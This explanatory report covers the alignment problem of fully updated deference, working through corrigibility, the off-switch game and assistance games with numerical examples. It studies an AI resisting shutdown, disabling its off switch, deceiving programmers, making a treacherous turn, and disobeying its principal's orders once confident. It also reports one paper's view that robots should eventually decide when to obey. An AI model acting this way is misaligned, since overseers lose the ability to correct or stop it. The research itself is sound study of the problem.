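# Fully updated deference: why an AI agent that learns its principal's preferences may stop accepting correction

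## What it means for an agent to accept correction

Fully updated deference is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. It concerns an agent, which is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, and its principal, the person or people it works for. A principal who sees the agent going wrong may want to correct it by stopping, redirecting or modifying it. The simplest correction is to switch it off. One proposal for making agents accept correction is to leave them unsure what the principal wants. This gives them a reason to defer, which means leaving a decision to the principal instead of acting on their own estimate. But such an agent also learns, and once it is "fully updated", having taken in all the evidence it thinks worth collecting, it may no longer have that reason to defer.

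### Why a fixed goal leads to resistance

Suppose a household robot's only goal is to fetch coffee for its principal. Decision theorists describe such a goal with a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for the outcomes the agent prefers. Here the utility is 10 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. Since the robot cannot be sure what an action will lead to, it compares actions by expected value, which it calculates by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. If there is one chance in ten that the principal will switch the robot off before it reaches the kitchen, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 9, and disabling it first has an expected value of 10. The robot therefore disables the switch, unless doing so has a downside worth more than 1 unit of utility.

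A machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody programs self-preservation into it, though some participants in the debate over AI risk have held otherwise. The robot in the example has no such program and no fear of death, but it stays switched on because doing so helps it fetch the coffee. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a line that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that the same holds for nearly any goal.

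Telling the robot about the mistake does not make it accept correction. Suppose it learns that its principal meant tea and now wants to reprogram it. The robot judges the change by its current goal, which a future of fetching tea would serve poorly. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the general point that an agent that maximises a utility function U has an incentive to stop its programmers from replacing U with U\*, even after it learns that they intended U\*. It may also have an incentive to deceive them. In the worst case, the agent behaves as if it had the intended goal until it is powerful enough to escape correction, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

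In 2015, Soares and colleagues wrote that when programmers at the time found a bug in an AI system, they simply stopped the system and changed it. The researchers expected trouble from agents autonomous and intelligent enough to consider ways to avoid being stopped, such as disabling the shutdown code, keeping people away from the shutdown button, talking them out of pressing it, or building a successor without one.

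### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues called the missing property corrigibility. A corrigible agent cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even if it would not have thought the correction necessary itself, and despite the default incentives to resist. At a minimum, it tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably it assists them. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure breaks, it tends to repair it, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or creates other agents, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

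To get something precise enough for proofs, Soares and colleagues shrink the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They had no plan to fit real agents with such buttons. The button served as a small model of correction in general, and they asked for a single utility function that meets five desiderata:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
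3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring the press about.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, it has the agent pursue its normal goal.

Each of these desiderata is easy to satisfy alone, but satisfying them all together is hard. Suppose an agent gets utility from its ordinary task while the button stays unpressed, and a fixed amount for shutting down once someone has pressed it. If that amount is too small, the agent will give up some utility to keep people from pressing the button. If it is too large, the agent gains by getting people to press the button, and might intentionally cause harm to persuade them. Designers can try to balance the two exactly, a technique called utility indifference, but this fails in other ways, and no design in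 the paper meets all five desiderata.

Another obvious patch is to subtract utility for deception, blocking the button, and other listed behaviors. Soares and colleagues reject this as well. An agent that still has a motive to mislead its programmers will search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception, and they think it unwise to run such a search even if the programmers expect it to fail. They compare the patch to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted an agent in which the motive to resist never arises.

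### Learning what the principal wants

Making an agent uncertain about its goal seemed to be a way to remove its motive to resist correction. In value learning, an agent infers what its principal wants from behaviour, instructions or other evidence. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, models such an agent as having a probability distribution over different values, which it updates when it receives new information. An agent that has such a distribution instead of one fixed goal has reward uncertainty.

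The coffee robot shows how updating works. Suppose its new goal is to bring its principal whichever drink she wants, and it scores 10 for the right drink and 0 otherwise. At the start of the day, it gives coffee a probability of 75% and tea 25%. This is its prior, the belief it holds before seeing the evidence. Then she reaches for the teapot, which she does on 90% of the mornings when she wants tea and 10% of the mornings when she wants coffee. The robot multiplies each drink's prior probability by the chance that she would reach for the teapot if she wanted that drink, which gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 for tea and 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 for coffee. Tea is now three times as likely as coffee, so its probability has risen to 75%. The revised belief is called the posterior.

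If the robot brings tea at once, the expected value is 7.5. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it will bring the right drink, for a value of 10. The difference of 2.5 is the value of information, which is how much better the robot expects to do by choosing after it hears the answer instead of before. Free information never has a negative value for an agent that reasons this way, because the agent can always ignore it. The value is zero when no possible answer would change what the agent does.

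*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a two-player game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique that infers a person's reward function (a utility function split into step-by-step rewards) from their behaviour, assuming that behaviour is at least roughly optimal. The paper identifies two flaws in using this technique directly. First, a robot that adopted its principal's reward function would come to want coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher, because a good teacher would stop to explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is.

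Their alternative was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later writers also call an assistance game. The game begins with a random draw of a parameter θ, which determines what the principal wants and stays fixed throughout. Only the principal observes θ, but both players know the prior it was drawn from. At every step, both see the state of the world, *s*, and the human principal chooses an action *a*ᴴ while the robot chooses *a*ᴿ. Both then see what the other did and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). Each tries to maximize the sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's payoff is therefore the principal's payoff, but only the principal knows the function that determines it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) opens with an example in which a person and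 a robot prepare a meal together. Only the person knows which meal she wants, and neither gets any reward unless they make that one.

"Cooperative" refers to an effect of the shared reward. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the agent has to infer θ from the principal's actions, and that the principal has an incentive to act informatively because a better-informed agent is more helpful. Teaching and learning don't have to be added to the players' objectives.

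A small example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first paper shows how this comes about. A person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her, where θ is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that began with every value of θ equally likely, and took her choice as direct evidence of her preference, would conclude that she favours staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, and the robot reads this as a sign that she hardly minds, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore loses 0.02 on the items she makes and gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

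These rules don't include an off switch. The hope was that acceptance of correction would emerge from the game, as teaching does. When the principal reaches for the switch, a robot in an assistance game has evidence that it was about to do something she does not want, whereas a robot with a fixed goal faces only an obstacle. Because the robot in the assistance game shares her reward, letting her stop it can be the better choice. In their paper on the off switch, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that assistance games lead naturally to corrigible incentives, without a shutdown rule or a special reward for obeying one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) states the condition that the shutdown instruction must carry information about which actions lead to valuable outcomes. It also shows that some programming errors in the reward function remove the incentive.

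In 2015, Soares and colleagues already doubted that uncertainty about the goal would be enough to make an agent accept correction. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and who assume that if it does something alarming they can let it know they are dissatisfied. The agent does not know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it has every incentive to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty about the drugs does not extend to the programmers' mistake, which is in the rule it uses to work out what to do.

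### Having the right goal and being possible to stop

An agent may be safe because its goal is right, or because people can stop it when its goal is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post for general readers, calls an AI "sovereign" if it is so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it. A sovereign takes commands as evidence about what people want, and would submit to shutdown only if the best version of those people genuinely wanted it. According to the post, nobody realistically expects to build one at the first attempt. The alternative is a corrigible AI, which lets its makers shut it down and try again, perhaps many times, until they get the goal right. Nayebi (2026) similarly presents corrigibility as a more "universally neutral" target than a specification of all human values.

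Value learning is a method for getting an agent's goal right, and its proponents hoped that it would also make the agent possible to stop before then. But if an agent accepts shutdown only when it concludes that shutdown serves its principal, it is only as reliable as its idea of what serves her, and she most needs the off switch when that idea is wrong. The switch would still be useful if the goal were correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent could know its principal's utility function exactly but lack some fact about the world that she has, and so choose a course she knows to be disastrous.

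### Where the problem came from

Three of the corrigibility paper's four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released the paper before the January 2015 workshop where it appeared. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), is dated 18 October. In 2016 a Berkeley group that included Russell published the assistance game and the off-switch game, a small assistance game in which the agent may act, switch itself off, or wait and let the principal decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the corrigibility paper, then set out the problem of fully updated deference on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He argued that an agent that expects to learn more later has a reason to resist shutdown now. He surveyed the existing proposals there "as of 2017", so at least the surviving version of the text dates from that year. On 3 October 2022 Astral Codex Ten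 retold the argument for a wider audience and printed an exchange about it between Russell and Yudkowsky.

Both men accept that an agent with a fixed and known goal will not want its principal to switch it off. They disagree about whether an agent that starts out uncertain of its principal's preferences will keep deferring to her as it learns them. When the coffee robot was 75% sure of its principal's taste, her answer was worth 2.5 to it. After a year of breakfasts it may be 99.9% sure, and her answer would then be worth 0.01.

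## How uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a reason to defer

The coffee robot had a reason to ask because the answer could change which drink it brought. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same reasoning in their off-switch game, where an agent can bypass its principal. They worked out when the agent would do better to let her decide.

### The moves and the payoffs

The agent is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room. The action is worth U to the principal. She knows U, but she cannot simply write down her utility function for the agent, which has only a probability distribution over the values U might take. The agent moves first and has three options:

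1. It can act at once, without giving the principal a say. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
2. It can switch itself off.
3. It can wait, which means telling the principal what it proposes to do and leaving the decision to her.

If the agent waits, the principal either presses the switch or lets the action go ahead. Agent and principal receive the same payoff:

| Agent's move | Principal presses the switch | Principal lets the action go ahead |
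|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | U |
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Switching the agent off is assigned a value of zero by convention, so U is negative whenever the principal would rather have the agent off than have it act. Her reply affects the outcome only if the agent waits for it.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell explained why the model lets the agent choose whether the switch works. The aim was to understand the incentive to bypass oversight, and a model can only show that incentive if it includes an option without oversight.

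Let π(U) be the chance that the principal lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. An agent that waits gets U with probability π(U) and 0 otherwise. The expected value of waiting is therefore E[π(U)U], where E means the average over everything the agent believes U might be. An agent that does not wait takes the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching itself off, worth 0. The incentive to defer is the difference:

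Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent waits if Δ is positive, takes the better of the other two options if Δ is negative, and is indifferent if Δ is zero.

### A principal who makes no mistakes

Suppose first that the principal is rational, meaning that she lets the action go ahead if U is at least 0 and presses the switch if U is below 0. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from Russell in which an assistant does not know whether its principal would like an expensive hotel. The assistant considers every value of U between −40 and 60 equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses, and the result is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8.

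The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would have regretted, which make up 40% of the cases and would have left her 20 worse off on average.

The same reasoning works for any belief about U. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so the definition of Δ becomes:

Δ = min( E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U] )

The advantage of waiting over acting is E[−U(1 − π(U))]. Only cases in which the principal presses the switch contribute to it. A rational principal presses only when U is negative, so −U is positive in those cases and the expression is the average loss she prevents. The advantage of waiting over switching off is E[π(U)U]. Only cases in which she lets the action go ahead contribute to it, and U is never negative in those cases, so the expression is the average gain she allows. Neither advantage can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, can't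 be either. If the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, both advantages are above zero and waiting is strictly the best move. In the hotel example the advantages are 8 and 18, so Δ is 8.

This holds however confident the agent is, but confidence affects the size of Δ. Neth also considers an assistant that thinks U is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, which makes it 90% sure that its principal wants the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so Δ is 0.5.

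Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study the size of Δ using normal distributions (bell curves). If the agent's belief about U has mean μ and standard deviation σ, waiting for a rational principal is worth μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worth 0.6915 + 0.7041, or about 1.396. Acting is worth 1, so Δ is about 0.396. This is the expected harm that the principal would prevent, since the agent believes the action has a 31% chance of being harmful, with an average harm of 1.28 if it is.

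With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is only 2.3%, and the average harm when it occurs is 0.19. Waiting is worth about 1.004, so Δ is about 0.004, roughly a ninetieth of its earlier value. Evidence about the principal's preferences tends to narrow the agent's belief, so learning tends to reduce Δ. A more favourable estimate also reduces it. With a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of 5 instead of 1, Δ is again about 0.004.

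If the mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 2, the agent's best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off, which is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.396, because the principal may know that the action is better than the agent expects. The agent therefore has no reason to switch itself off either. This matters because an agent that always shut down would be safe but useless.

### Why a switch pressed at random earns no deference

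If a faulty switch replaced the principal and stopped the agent 31% of the time, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 0.69 to an agent whose belief has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. That is the 69% chance of being able to act multiplied by the average value of acting. The agent would do better to disable the switch and act, which is worth 1 on average. A rational principal would stop this agent just as often, but waiting for her is worth 1.396 because she stops only the harmful actions.

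If the chance of going ahead is a constant p, waiting is worth p × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so waiting is never better than the best of those two options, though it can tie, for example when the switch never trips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off at random to being struck by lightning, and they liken the ties to utility indifference, the balancing technique that Soares and colleagues had tried.

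Uncertainty about the goal is not enough to make an agent defer. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves exactly as it would if the average of the possible reward functions were its known goal. An uncertain agent has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it treats a human's decision to press the switch as evidence that the agent's action was bad.

### Deferring and learning

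Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of that theorem in 1967. Suppose an agent will receive one of several signals *e*, with probabilities *p*(*e*), before choosing among options *f*. Then:

Σ *p*(*e*) max E[*f* | *e*] ≥ max E[*f*]

The left side is the expected value of choosing after the signal, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The left side cannot be smaller because the agent, like the coffee robot, can always ignore the signal. In the off-switch game, the signal is the principal's reply, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

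Neth points out a gap in the analogy. An agent that defers gives up the option of acting after the principal refuses, while an agent that merely hears her reply keeps it. If the principal never errs, the agent loses nothing by deferring, because it would not want to act against a refusal anyway. But suppose the assistant that is 90% sure about the hotel thinks there is a small chance ε that her reply is misleading, perhaps because it misheard her or she is deceiving herself. Deferring is now worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than the 40 it gets by booking without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

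At an error rate of 2%, the booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8 after a refusal. An assistant free to ignore the answer would listen and then book anyway. Good's theorem still holds, because listening doesn't make the assistant worse off, but the principal gains nothing from it.

Good's theorem itself holds only if the agent maximises expected utility, learning does not itself reduce utility, and the agent is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth doubts that real AI systems would meet these conditions. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can rationally turn down information that it could acquire without loss, for fear that it will mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sensible agent would assign some probability to getting it wrong. The misleading replies are the more serious objection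 because they require no unusual decision theory and an error rate of little more than one in a hundred is enough.

### A principal who makes mistakes

In some cases, an agent clearly should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

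Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five quantities settle the agent's choice, whatever the shape of its belief and whatever kinds of mistake the principal makes. They are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the chances that the principal decides correctly in each of those two cases. It follows that waiting beats acting only when

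(chance of a bad action) × (average loss) × (chance she stops it)

is larger than

(chance of a good action) × (average gain) × (chance she wrongly stops it).

For the confident hotel assistant, this means comparing 0.5 × (1 − ε), the harm it expects her to prevent, with 40.5 × ε, the benefit it expects her to block by mistake. Because 0.5 is so much smaller than 40.5, even a small error rate ends its deference.

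Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse one kind of fallible principal in more detail. A "noisily rational" principal lets the action go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0 she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows her decisions approach coin tosses. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If β is 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time.

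When the agent's belief is normal, a standard identity gives E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Subtracting the value of the agent's best alternative leaves:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

C is the event that the principal overrides the agent's best guess. If μ is positive, this means pressing the switch, and if μ is negative, it means letting the action go ahead. The term |μ|Pr(C) is what the agent would expect to lose if these overrides were unrelated to U. The agent weighs this loss against σ²E[π′(U)], the benefit of her knowledge. The slope π′ measures how quickly her probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and so how closely her decisions follow her interests. The factor σ² is the variance of the agent's belief, so her knowledge is worth more when the agent is less sure. For the faulty switch that trips 31% of the time, the slope is zero, so only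 the loss of 0.31 remains.

Applying the formula to the two normal beliefs from before, with β set to 1, gives the following results:

| Agent's belief about U | Value of acting | Δ, rational principal | Δ, noisily rational principal (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 2 | 1 | 0.396 | 0.562 − 0.352 = 0.210 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.048 − 0.279 = −0.231 |

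The less certain agent still defers, although it knows that the principal errs. The more certain one acts without her.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that for such a principal, Δ is at least zero if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/2β. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the agent defers as long as β is no more than 2. A principal at that limit would wrongly stop an action worth 1 about 38% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit falls to 0.125, where she would wrongly stop such an action only about once in 3,000 times. Keeping σ artificially high would preserve deference, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it makes the agent less useful.

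An agent that is certain of U has no reason to defer to anyone. Suppose it believes U is exactly *u*. If *u* is positive, Δ is −*u*(1 − π(*u*)), the expected loss from the principal wrongly stopping the agent. If *u* is negative, Δ is *u*π(*u*), the expected harm from her wrongly letting it act. Neither value can be above zero, and each equals zero only if she is sure to decide correctly. (The preprint of *The Off-Switch Game* attaches its two expressions to the wrong signs of *u*, but its conclusion is the same.) The agent is therefore indifferent between deferring to a perfect principal and bypassing her, and it prefers to bypass an imperfect one.

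### What the model assumes

The game lasts for one round, so an agent that shuts down gives up only the action it proposed. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, extend the game to 100 rounds and give the agent two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The agent proposes the bad action and the principal tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the agent does better to stay on, do nothing for now, and propose the other action next. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by letting the principal reply "wait" as well as "shut down". The agent can then infer from "shut down" that she expects nothing good from its other action either.

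Asking also has no downside in the original game, since an approved action yields the same U as one taken without permission. If each question takes some of the principal's attention, the agent should ask only when Δ exceeds the value of that attention. For the agent whose Δ is 0.004, almost any interruption outweighs the benefit of asking. Freedman and Gleave do not think that acting without asking is always a fault, because a household robot that asked before picking up every mug would be practically useless.

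The argument assumes that there is only one agent. Agrawal and colleagues show that several agents, each of which would defer if the others were switched off, may stop deferring once they take one another's actions into account. This can happen only when the actions interact, so that the value of the joint action differs from the sum of the actions' separate values.

In the model, the agent and the principal also share a payoff, and the agent's prior is correct. The proof that Δ is positive requires the agent to believe that U could be negative, whatever U actually is. If a programming error leads the agent to give zero probability to a likely harm, it sees no loss for the principal to prevent. Its incentive to wait is then zero at best, and negative if it thinks she might stop it by mistake. Carey raised this objection. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left misspecification for later work,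 along with the case in which the agent has ways of learning about U besides the principal's reply.

Finally, the principal knows what is at stake. She can see the value of the proposed action, and the agent knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep the principal rational. In their main example, she wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

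| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always waits, the principal has to decide without knowing which code it has. The best she can do is refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and waits only when it has the newer code. The older code does little damage on the wrong system, and when the agent asks, the principal can infer that it has the newer code, which she should allow only on version 2.0. The agent therefore serves a perfectly rational principal better by bypassing her half the time.

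Garber and colleagues also prove that an agent can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to what the principal already sees, even when neither of them knows everything. But when each sees something the other does not, giving the principal more information can make the agent defer less.

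## How learning weakens that reason

In the off-switch game, the agent's belief about U is fixed before play begins. A real agent would keep learning about its principal from her instructions, her reactions to earlier actions and the choices she makes for herself. If she never errs, this evidence can lower Δ towards zero but never below it. If she sometimes errs, Δ can fall below zero while the agent still has serious doubts about U, and from then on the agent does better by acting without her.

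### An example of eroding deference

The example below was made up for this report. An agent is considering an action worth U to its principal, and its belief about U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Before it decides, it can watch her reactions to similar actions. Each observation equals U plus normal noise with variance 4. If the agent waits for her decision, she makes the wrong call 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad and however much is at stake.

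With normal beliefs and normal noise, the reciprocals of the variances add. The reciprocal of the agent's variance starts at 1/4 and each observation adds another 1/4, so after *n* observations the variance is 4/(*n* + 1) and the standard deviation is 2/√(*n* + 1). New evidence would normally also move the mean, but the example keeps it at 1 for simplicity.

The agent's best alternative to waiting is to act. Waiting prevents 95% of the expected harm and blocks 5% of the expected benefit, so:

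Δ = 0.95 · E[max(−U, 0)] − 0.05 · E[max(U, 0)]

| Observations | Standard deviation | Chance of harm | Harm prevented | Benefit blocked | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 31% | 0.376 | 0.070 | 0.306 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 24% | 0.190 | 0.060 | 0.130 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 19% | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 13% | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 11% | 0.041 | 0.052 | −0.011 |
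| 10 | 0.60 | 5% | 0.012 | 0.051 | −0.039 |

Δ reaches zero at a standard deviation of about 0.88, which the agent passes at the fifth observation. The agent then stops asking, although it still assigns an 11% chance to the action being harmful. With a perfect principal, Δ would be 0.044 after the fifth observation and the agent would wait.

As the agent learns, it expects its actions to do less harm, so the harm it expects the principal to prevent shrinks towards zero. The benefit it expects her to block hardly changes, because the agent's learning doesn't make her more reliable. With unlimited evidence, Δ would settle at −0.05, the expected loss from letting her decide about an action known to be worth 1.

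The agent defers for longer when its principal is more reliable. If she errs 1% of the time, the agent stops waiting at the eleventh observation, and if she errs 10% of the time, it stops at the second. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the off-switch result degrades if the human is irrational or the agent overconfident. Neither fault has to be severe, since the agent in the table stops waiting even though the principal is right 19 times out of 20 and the agent is exactly as confident as its evidence warrants.

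Holding the mean at 1 affects when deference ends, but not whether it ends. At an error rate of 5%, the agent stops waiting once its mean is more than about 1.14 standard deviations from zero. It then acts if the mean is positive and switches itself off if the mean is negative. Disappointing observations can postpone the end of deference by pulling a positive mean towards zero. But as evidence accumulates, the mean approaches the true value of U and the standard deviation shrinks, so the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero grows without limit unless U is exactly zero.

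The agent can also stop deferring when the principal's error rate varies. A noisily rational principal makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but Agrawal and colleagues' condition for deference, |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, still fails once σ is small enough. If β is 0.5, she allows an action worth 1 about 88% of the time. The agent in the example would then be indifferent between deferring and acting after three observations, and would act without her after four.

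### Which of the principal's mistakes matter

To find the five quantities that settle the agent's choice, Wängberg and colleagues replaced a fallible principal with a random draw between two rational ones, one who wants what she wants and one who wants the exact opposite. A principal who errs 5% of the time becomes a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. What either would do depends only on whether U is positive or negative, so the whole game reduces to four cases, and averaging over them gives the value of each move. (The paper's printed condition for preferring to act could never hold, because of a slip in the algebra. The expected values in the proof of its main theorem are correct.)

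Learning changes three of the five quantities. Over the first five observations in the example, the chance of harm falls from 31% to 11%, the average loss if the action is harmful falls from 1.28 to 0.39, and the average gain if it is good falls from 2.02 to 1.17. The principal's reliability on good actions and on bad ones stays the same, but one matters more than the other.

If she caught every harmful action but wrongly stopped 5% of the good ones, the agent would still stop deferring at the fifth observation. If she instead allowed every good action but caught only half of the harmful ones, Δ would be half the expected harm, which is always above zero, so the agent would keep deferring as long as it had any doubt. When the agent favours an action, only her false alarms give it a reason to bypass her. A cautious principal who stops anything that looks doubtful will therefore lose the agent's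 deference sooner than a permissive one, even if she catches more of the harm.

The shape of the agent's belief also matters, which can be hard to see when the belief is modeled as a normal curve. Suppose an agent gives an action a 99% chance of being worth 1.11 and a 1% chance of being worth −10. Its mean is 1, as in the table. With a 5% error rate, the principal prevents an expected harm of 0.095 and blocks an expected benefit of 0.055, so the agent defers even though it is 99% sure that the action is good. The agent in the table, by contrast, acts alone when it is 89% sure. An agent therefore keeps much of its reason to defer if the evidence still leaves a small chance of disaster.

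### Learning from the principal's own orders

The observations in the worked example come from outside the game. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) instead studied a robot that learns from the orders it is supposed to follow. At each step the principal orders one of several actions, and the robot hears the order before choosing what to do. An action's value is θᵀφ, a weighted sum of its numerical features φ. The weights θ stay fixed, and only the principal knows them. She is noisily rational, meaning that she orders an action worth *v* with probability proportional to e^(*v*/β). Each step is independent of the next, so the robot never has to give up reward now to learn something for later.

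The researchers compared this robot with one that obeys blindly, using two measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the current order. The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from the robot's own choice minus the expected reward from following the order, so it is zero for a robot that always obeys. They proved three results about these measures:

1. The best robot averages θ over everything it has learned and takes the action that scores highest under that average. Its autonomy advantage is never negative at any step.
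2. This robot obeys every order if and only if the principal is perfectly rational.
3. If a robot's estimate of θ converges on the truth, its obedience converges on the probability that the principal's order is the best available action.

The advantage is never negative because obeying is always one of the robot's options. The second result holds because a rational principal's order must be the best action under every set of weights that could explain her past orders, so the robot has no reason to disobey it. If she is only noisily rational, the robot can treat an order as a mistake, and it has more reason to do so after seeing many earlier orders that suggest different preferences.

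By the third result, a robot that has learned θ follows an order only when it would have taken the same action unprompted, so orders have no influence on what it does except in ties, where it takes her choice. Compared with obeying her every time, the robot gains the full difference between what perfect orders and her actual orders would have earned.

This robot always listens to its principal, never blocks her, and uses every order as evidence, yet its obedience still declines. Unlike an agent that defers in the off-switch game, it keeps the option of acting against her reply. Free and useful communication is therefore not enough to preserve obedience if the robot makes the final choice.

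Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and β set to 2, drawing the weights and features from standard normal distributions. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the orders so far most probable. Over 100 steps, its autonomy advantage rose towards the maximum, and its obedience fell until it followed the principal only when her order was optimal. They then varied β between 1 and 10. When the principal made more errors, the robot could gain more in the long run, but the advantage took longer to build up because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

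That delay doesn't occur in the worked example, because the principal's error rate there has no effect on the quality of the agent's evidence. If the agent learns mainly from her decisions, her mistakes give it a reason to overrule her but also make it slower to learn when it should.

How early a robot disobeys depends on how it estimates θ. Milli and colleagues proved that the maximum-likelihood robot, with a suitable limit on the size of the weights, follows the first order it receives if some set of weights would make that order optimal. It therefore follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. The robot with the highest average reward may disobey that order, because its prior can outweigh a single order.

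Some orders fail even the weaker test. Suppose three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the principal orders the middle one. Whatever the weights, its value lies between the other two, so it can never be the single best action. The robot concludes that she made a mistake and disobeys on the first step. But she might have a reason that the features leave out. In further simulations, robots that lacked some of the relevant features obeyed less than they should have.

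The theorems hold for any principal who fits the model. The simulations show how quickly obedience falls for one set of parameters and an artificial principal who errs in the way the robot assumes. They had no human participants, so they do not establish how many orders it would take for obedience to fall with a real person. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should meanwhile make them err on the side of obedience.

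### What the agent learns and the principal does not know

Deference to a perfectly rational principal can also fail if the agent knows things she doesn't, as in the file-deletion game. Garber and colleagues proved that if the principal's observations add nothing to what the agent sees, the two can do as well as possible without the agent ever waiting for her. An agent that learns her preferences and circumstances moves closer to that condition.

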